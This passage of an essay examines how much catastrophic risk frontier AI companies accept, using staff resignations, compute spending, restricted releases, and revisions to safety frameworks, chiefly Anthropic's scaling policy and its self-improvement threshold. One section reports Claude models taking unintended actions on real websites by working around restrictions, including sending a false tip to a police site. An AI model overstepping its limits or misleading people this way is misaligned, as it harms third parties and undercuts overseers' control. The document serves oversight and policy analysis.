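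Lennard's suspicion about money applies to these specialists too, since grants and jobs in AI safety depend on people believing that AI is dangerous. But few of them would profit if investors thought a chatbot company's product was godlike. Amodei's 10–25% is high compared with the typical answer from AI researchers in 2023 but unremarkable among these specialists, so he could have arrived at it without thinking about sales.

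Both surveys measured how large participants thought the risk was, not how much risk they would accept. A participant who put the risk at 25% may have thought that even 0.1% would be too much. Other surveys, discussed later, measure acceptable risk directly. A July 2026 letter comes closer to expressing a preference about risk. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. They were asking for less risk than their employers were taking, although the letter didn't give a number and most of them gave up very little by signing it.

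### People who left

Resigning is better evidence of sincerity because it can be expensive. Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, writing that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its general abilities. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees receive their first shares after six. By leaving, he gave up those shares shortly before the expected share sale. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

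He did keep his shares in OpenAI, but they could lose value if people took his warning seriously, so he was also speaking against his remaining financial interest. He gained a great deal of attention too, which some people would value more than money. Still, marketing is a poor explanation for why a man would give up shares in a company to call it irresponsible.

Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, emphasizes Coxon's short time at Anthropic. That is a fair reason not to treat him as an authority on the company, and Coxon told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. His departure is strong evidence of what he believes, but much weaker evidence of what Anthropic has done.

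David Robinson's departure from OpenAI a few weeks later was almost the opposite case. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that he had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. He was in a good position to judge how the company handled risk. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and argued that they need the rigour of nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

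Robinson's main complaint concerned OpenAI's method of releasing models, finding problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. A company can learn this way only as long as it survives the failures. Even someone with a low p(doom) could share his objection, because it is to the method and doesn't depend on a particular probability of extinction.

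It is less clear what he gave up by leaving. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese report on the resignation, reports that online critics want everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. The critics say people tend to find their moral compass once they no longer need to work. Their demand is reasonable, because someone who leaves after his shares have made him rich may be just as sincere as Coxon, but his departure doesn't prove it in the same way.

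Geoffrey Hinton was 75 and had worked at Google for a decade when he left in May 2023, so he gave up less than a younger researcher would have. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how his words affected Google. He added that Google had acted responsibly, so his departure was not a protest against the company's level of risk. It matters more for interpreting his later statements, because he no longer speaks as an employee of a company that sells AI.

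None of these people made themselves safer by resigning. Coxon is as exposed to an AI catastrophe as he was the day before he left, and Anthropic can hire another pretraining researcher. In exchange for his shares, he could stop contributing to the danger and speak freely about it. His choice shows how much he would pay to avoid taking part, but not how much risk he would accept for himself or think acceptable for humanity if the decision were his.

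### People who stayed

Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon, estimated the chance of human extinction at more than 10%, and kept his job. In the same post, he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. His job is to make the technology less dangerous, so staying does not necessarily mean that he finds the risk acceptable. If he believes that the risk would be the same or slightly higher without him, he could stay without adding to it, even if he wanted it to be zero.

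His colleague Drake Thomas wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of getting through the situation alive. Zeteo responded by asking whether he and his colleagues would do so when the share sale brings in billions. The challenge is only partly fair, because nobody is offering Thomas that exchange and destroying his shares wouldn't by itself make anyone safer. But it does show that his statement is weak evidence of sincerity, since he can't be held to it. Giving the money to AI safety work, or giving up the shares so that they don't influence his judgment, would be more convincing than the offer.

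Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, thinks that researchers who prioritize safety should leave frontier AI companies. In an October 2026 open letter, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, he told researchers that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He wrote that Altman and Amodei had recently given speeches to the UN Security Council very similar to his own, but were not acting like leaders who believed they had a choice.

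In the letter, Bengio writes that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that his life's work was harmless. Inferring risk tolerance from conduct works only if people first estimate the danger and then decide whether to work on AI. If they instead adjust the estimate so that they can keep working, their stated probability will be too low, and they will seem more cautious than they are. Hubinger has evidently not persuaded himself that the danger is small. If he is deceiving himself, it is more likely to be about how much good he can do by staying.

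Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. Safety researchers who defend staying usually add that somebody has to make the most advanced models safer, that they can do this only inside the companies that have those models, and that a company without safety researchers would be more reckless. Some also say that no company should be allowed to build superintelligence with today's knowledge, but that leaving would not stop it. Bengio rejects the argument from the race and offers LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, as an alternative. He has an interest here too, since the letter also invites readers to work with him. But a real alternative weakens the excuse that safety researchers can only be useful inside a frontier company.

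Coxon gave a less flattering account of why people stay. In an interview with *Time* that Bengio quotes, he described an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people assume the race will happen anyway and try to make their own part of it as safe as they can. Ishual and Bagiński, in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, similarly write that many worried employees consider the race unacceptable and would prefer a ban on building artificial general intelligence, and argue that these employees should say so openly. Speaking out at least shows outsiders that an employee doesn't endorse the risk he works under, which they can't tell if he stays silent.

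What we can infer from someone's decision to stay therefore depends on their job. Coxon's work made models more capable, so by his own account he was adding to the danger, and continuing would have meant accepting his share of it. Hubinger's work is meant to reduce the danger, so the two could make opposite choices even with the same beliefs and risk tolerance. A safety researcher's decision to stay is mostly evidence of how useful he thinks he is.

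A chief executive can't rely on that defence so easily, because he directs both kinds of work. After Coxon resigned, Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). It is hard to argue that he misunderstood the warning, so his defence has to rest on his belief that Anthropic lowers the risk overall, or on the benefits he expects.

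Resignations may also change the companies. If the people least willing to contribute to the danger tend to leave, those who remain will on average be more tolerant of risk, more optimistic, or more confident that they can help. Bengio's appeal would strengthen this effect if it succeeded, unless so many people left that a company had to build more slowly.

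## What the companies have done: spending, releases and acts of restraint

In May 2023 the heads of three of the four frontier companies, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Legg and Ibrahim of Google DeepMind also signed, as did two co-founders of xAI, though Musk's name is not among the prominent signatories. The statement did not commit anyone to building more slowly, so the signatories broke no promise by continuing, but after signing it none of them could claim to be unaware of the danger.

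In March 2023 Musk signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada earlier that month, and he announced the company in July, before the six months were up. The letter asked for a pause by everyone and no leading company announced one, so founding xAI didn't strictly contradict it. Still, he added a competitor, and he could not argue, as the head of an established laboratory can, that the company would carry on without him. That makes founding xAI easier to attribute to one person than most decisions in this field. Together with the 10–20% chance he gave the next year that AI "goes bad", it suggests that he accepts a substantial risk, unless he thought one more competitor would make the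 outcome safer.

### Spending and speed

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it spent nearly $10 billion, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI. Its spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

Anthropic's commitments are far larger. On 10 November 2026 it amended its share-sale prospectus to show $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

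Contracts that a company can get out of help it keep the option of stopping, but only some of Anthropic's commitments are of this kind. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that in the early November version of the filing, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total was subject to conditions or termination rights. Anthropic would apparently owe the other $680 billion or so, roughly three-quarters of the total, even if it never trained another model. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story from September, likewise reported that an earlier plan with six partners depended largely on deals the company could not cancel.

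Anthropic could use the capacity to serve existing models, but it would still have to pay for it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's cash at $131 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. That annual revenue is slightly less than the $70.7 billion due in the next 12 months, before salaries and other costs. Its cash can cover the gap for a while, but in the longer run the company needs much higher sales, which are hard to imagine without better models. Its leaders have made stopping later much more expensive by signing these contracts.

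OpenAI's plans are of a similar size. It told investors in February 2026 that it would need about $600 billion of computing, and by July its projection had risen to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Under the same projection, it would use up $278 billion in cash through 2030 even though its revenue would grow tenfold (Shilov, 2026, *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*). In 2025 it spent $34 billion and took in $13 billion, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Stan (2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). A projection is easier to abandon than a contract, so the $856 billion is weaker evidence of commitment than Anthropic's obligations.

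Google's spending on frontier AI is harder to isolate because its parent company also builds data centres for search, YouTube and outside customers. Tom's Hardware reports that the four largest cloud companies, presumably including Google, were on course to spend more than $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

These sums overstate how much the companies spend on making AI more capable, since much of the computing is used to run existing models for customers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing Anthropic uses to train its models.

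Releases show more directly how fast the companies are building. In 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, launched Claude Fable 5 in June and released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, along with several versions of its Opus model during the year. In its newsletter that week, Epoch AI reported that Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on an index that combines many tests of ability, beating the record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this five-point gain equalled more than four months of progress at the usual rate. About a week later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Fable 5.2. Google had released its own new generation, Gemini 4, by October.

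The research behind these releases is also speeding up. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated in November that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

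Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, a trend that could end in recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. According to The Decoder, the company warns that occasional misalignment could become more common and harder to understand until people lose control of the systems. Yet Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as putting recursive self-improvement at the core of its business plan, because the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic is deliberately pursuing the development that worries it most, which is stronger evidence that it accepts the risk than how much it spends on computing.

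### What the companies held back

In the best-known act of restraint of 2026, Anthropic decided in April not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack computer systems. It instead gave selected organisations access to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. An Epoch AI review in June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic therefore had a real reason for caution, and the restricted release gave defenders time to fix flaws.

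The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic gave up whatever it would have earned by selling Mythos widely in the meantime, which could have been a great deal. It could evidently bear the loss, since its revenue grew by about 144% in the quarter that contained most of the restriction, according to figures Fortune reported in November.

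Restricting access to a model reduces the chance that criminals will misuse it. It does much less to reduce the danger that AI escapes its developers' control, because that danger begins when they train the model and use it inside the company. By the time Anthropic restricted Mythos, it had already taken whatever risk there was in building it, and it went on to build more capable models. The restriction is good evidence that Anthropic will accept little risk from letting strangers use a powerful hacking tool, but it provides very little evidence of how much risk the company will accept to build one.

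In October Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. One model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

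This measure does address what AI might do of its own accord. Its drawbacks are mostly scientific, because tests without the real internet are less realistic and may miss behaviour that appears only online. It is unclear how long the suspension will last. The suspension applied to testing and did not stop Anthropic from training models or releasing Fable 5.2 a month later.

In the third and most recent case, Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they withheld the names of the algorithms and their methods. This meant giving up the scientific credit for publishing, at least for now. But even a company indifferent to extinction would have had good reasons to do the same, because publication would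 have endangered its own systems too, and security researchers routinely keep a flaw quiet until people can fix it. Withholding the details also doesn't slow development, since the models that found the weaknesses already exist and the companies can keep improving them.

Some secrecy is harder to classify. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the company's accelerating research, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but any company would also want to keep such information from its competitors, so the redaction is very weak evidence of Anthropic's attitude to risk.

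Slower development would directly reduce the risk of building, but so far the companies have mainly made offers to slow down. Anthropic says it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, a step each could take by itself. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

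One of his proposed measures was pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. He also pointed out that loss does not measure what models learn in the second stage, when they are trained to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss while its models continued to improve. In early December these were still proposals. An offer to slow down does not require a company to do anything until somebody accepts it, so it is much weaker evidence of low risk tolerance than an actual delay would be.

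### How much goes to safety

How much people spend to reduce a danger is also evidence of how much risk they will tolerate. A homeowner who says there is a one-in-four chance of fire but spends almost nothing on smoke alarms either doesn't believe the estimate or is willing to accept a very high risk.

Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work took up about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That computing cost at most about $600 million a quarter, which is 6% of Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure that summer. The true amount was lower, because much of that spending went on serving customers.

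The 6% figure covers a single week and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. It also leaves out staff, who may matter more, since a researcher can do important work on a small model. Anthropic adds in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to change if the industry coordinated on slowing down. The figure therefore reflects competition as well as Anthropic's view of how much safety work is enough.

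A low share also doesn't prove a high tolerance for risk. If safety researchers are short of ideas rather than chips, doubling their computing might barely reduce the danger, and even a very cautious company could reasonably stop at 6%. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is compatible with that explanation. But if money can't speed up safety research, a company can still give it more time by slowing its other work, and Anthropic has instead been speeding up.

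OpenAI once promised a much larger share. In July 2023, five weeks after the extinction statement, it said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received anything close to that amount, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. The promise covered only computing power secured by July 2023, and a fifth of that would be a tiny fraction of what OpenAI has now.

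Outsiders cannot check figures like these. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing between capability research, safety research and serving customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports. He mainly sees this as a first step towards slowing development, since nobody can enforce a limit on research without knowing how companies use their computing. Regular reports would also show whether a company devotes a larger share of its computing to safety research as its leaders' warnings become more urgent.

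### Whose choices these are

A company's conduct reflects its investors, board and rivals as well as its chief executive. At Google DeepMind, Hassabis runs the laboratory, but Google's parent company sets the budget for the data centres, so that budget does not show how much risk he is personally willing to accept.

Anthropic's leaders have much more freedom. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake will elect most of the board. The seven co-founders, including Amodei, will control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore could not dismiss Amodei for building more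 slowly.

Investors could still make it unpleasant for Anthropic to hold back a model. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes how analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a stronger model first, even if Anthropic had been right to wait. A falling share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money for the computing it has promised to buy, and would reduce the wealth of employees who hold its stock. But Amodei and his co-founders foresaw this pressure when they chose to sell shares and sign those contracts, so it is a poor excuse for accepting more risk later.

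Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down by mentioning it only briefly, so that it sounds like a normal company. Buying the shares reveals little about how much extinction risk an investor would accept, because refusing to buy them offers no protection from a catastrophe, and buying them may make the investor richer if none occurs.

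## What risk the companies' written safety policies accept

A complete risk tolerance specifies a harm and the highest probability of that harm that a company will accept. An AI company could state one in its safety framework, a published policy that sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks of twelve companies, including the four frontier companies, and found no complete risk tolerance in any of them.

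### Harms without probabilities

The twelve companies published their frameworks after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, taken from the system that Campos and colleagues had adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment earned a higher score than a phrase such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and OpenAI was second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%.

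The scores for setting a risk tolerance were lower still. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, while almost all the others were below 10%. The companies that scored highest had described the harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Neither company gives the probability it would accept. OpenAI could publish the same definition whether it was willing to accept a 1% chance of such a disaster each year or only a one-in-a-million chance.

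The frameworks are weakest on loss of control, which is central to many warnings about extinction. xAI does not define how much loss-of-control risk it will tolerate. Google DeepMind explicitly declines to set risk acceptance criteria for misalignment because it considers its thresholds there exploratory. Across the twelve companies, the median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

These scores describe only documents, and a company may be more careful in private than its framework suggests, or may break the promises it has published. The researchers also checked whether a framework described a process, but did not judge the quality of that process. They were comparing a young industry with some that have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores were to be expected.

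The lack of a reliable way to measure the probability of an AI catastrophe is a better excuse for omitting an estimate of that probability than for omitting a risk tolerance. A tolerance is a decision about how much risk is too much, and a company can make that decision before it can measure how close it is to the limit. Stelling and colleagues point out that setting a tolerance also lets outsiders see when the company relaxes its standard.

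Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, after the researchers had finished scoring the previous version. The rewrite still contains no probability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the worst things advanced AI might do, such as threatening humanity's existence or destabilising the systems the whole world depends on. It describes what the industry would have to do to keep these risks "reliably low", but doesn't say how low that is.

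The new policy does come closer to a risk tolerance by requiring Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and explain whether the models' benefits justify those risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that severe, pervasive misalignment the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely". These estimates of current risk don't show how much more risk Anthropic would accept before stopping.

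### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank until it knew more.

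Under that policy, Anthropic implicitly accepted whatever risk remained once the required safeguards were in place. It hadn't set even an implied limit for the most dangerous future models, because it hadn't yet decided which safeguards they would need.

Anthropic loosened several details over the next two years. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from many users getting around a model's restrictions, and that a few employees capable of theft made little difference.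 That argument is reasonable, but the change also made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards.

By May 2025, Anthropic's promise to pause also had an exception. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause from that month's version of the policy under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered them, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

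Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped the company's unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

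In a post, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change, one of which was that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that by the time the trials finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had adopted the stricter safeguards in such cases as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade anyone else to do the same.

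The second reason was that the political climate had turned against regulation. The third was that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. As an example, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made them easy to meet, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

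The timing suggests that the promise to stop was about to become hard to keep. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had written on its policy page that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though it had decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was still below it. Anthropic acknowledges the connection, saying it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would be hard, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to decide whether to keep it.

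### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect in July 2026. It was apparently still current in mid-November, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found nothing newer on Anthropic's policy page than the August risk report. The policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate research, the company writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about safety.

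An appendix to Anthropic's safety policy lists three situations in which competitors' behaviour triggers a commitment. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

In the first scenario, Anthropic has built a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, it commits to delaying development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The commitment lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.

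In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and will delay its own work until it can do so.

In the third situation, a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

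None of these commitments covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. For that case, Anthropic says only, at the top of the appendix, that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in circumstances the list leaves out. It added this point in April, after readers asked for clarification, and described it as making explicit a freedom it already had.

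The appendix also changed the default when Anthropic is uncertain about its competitors from pausing to continuing. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic had to have the safeguards or pause, unless a reckless competitor gave it grounds for an exception. Under the current version, it may continue unless it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors that requires a delay. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

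Anthropic's policy still includes some procedural checks. If the company finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies continuing partly because others would impose much of that risk anyway, it must explain how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the decision relies heavily on that argument, the board and the trust that elects most board members must both approve the risk report. Otherwise, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision.

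### Competitor clauses at the other companies

Google DeepMind has moved in the same direction. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of its framework allows the company to justify a release by how little risk it adds relative to competitors, which the earlier version they examined did not. Google DeepMind also judges dangerous capabilities against what "widely available" models can already do, so the same ability may cause less concern once a rival has released it.

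OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, which lets the company judge whether its safeguards are adequate by looking at what competitors do. The framework also promises to "halt further development" when a model reaches its critical thresholds. This is firmer than anything Anthropic now promises to do alone, but it may take effect very late. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, while Anthropic's equivalent is a doubling of the speed of progress. OpenAI's leaders also keep the final say on all decisions, including "accepting residual risks".

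Each of these clauses makes sense for a single company, but together they can remove any minimum standard. Suppose one company weakens a safeguard to release a model sooner. A second company can now do the same, because the extra risk it adds is small compared with what the first has already created. A third can cite both to justify doing the same. No company breaks its own policy, and if the first later reviews its decision, it will find that its safeguards are normal for the industry. Stelling and colleagues report this concern, along with the argument for such clauses from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed limits put careful companies at a disadvantage if others ignore them.

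A company can also remove a limit without being prompted by a competitor. xAI's draft framework from February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. In August xAI published its final framework without those thresholds. It also replaced "would" with "may" in many of its commitments, and now says only that it "may" shut a system down if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". If Musk believes there is a 10–20% chance that AI goes bad, xAI's written policy does very little to limit the company's contribution to that risk.

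### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic reached the most advanced threshold in its policy, which is meant to detect when AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Anthropic can reach this threshold in two ways. The first is for AI to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for AI capabilities to improve at twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. In the second case, automation must also plausibly be responsible for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

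In the policy's example of doubling the rate of progress, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate fits two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic says this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The company clarified the wording in April and changed it again in July so that the threshold doesn't apply if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

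Anthropic made the announcement in the paperwork for its share sale. Zinner compared three versions of the paperwork and found no separate announcement. On 26 October Anthropic said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, in the safety documentation for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that the model itself did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

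METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how fast the company was improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees, took no payment, and measured progress with Anthropic's version of a broad index of AI capabilities. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

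These results are consistent with Anthropic having crossed the line, but they don't prove it. They also cover only past progress, while Anthropic relied on a forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so the public can't check the basis for the decision.

The threshold may have been met earlier. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less certain and said the true figure was plausibly above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with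 Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR had questioned Anthropic's reasoning on this subject once before. In May, METR (2026) found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

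Under the policy, crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to slow down. It had to carry out plans for ambitious security research, detailed records of all critical AI development, systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, and an internal team better at defeating its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. It had already started or finished some of this work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached the last of these goals for its safeguards against biological weapons on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic must also have outside experts review any future risk report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

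Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for the industry as a whole, but has not promised to meet it before continuing. Under that standard, a developer at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that nobody could use its models to cause a catastrophe, including its own chief executive and state-backed hackers who steal the models. It should also be able to show that its models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic has committed to delay when it is in the lead, but that commitment probably did not apply, because OpenAI's best public model was roughly level with Anthropic's within about a week.

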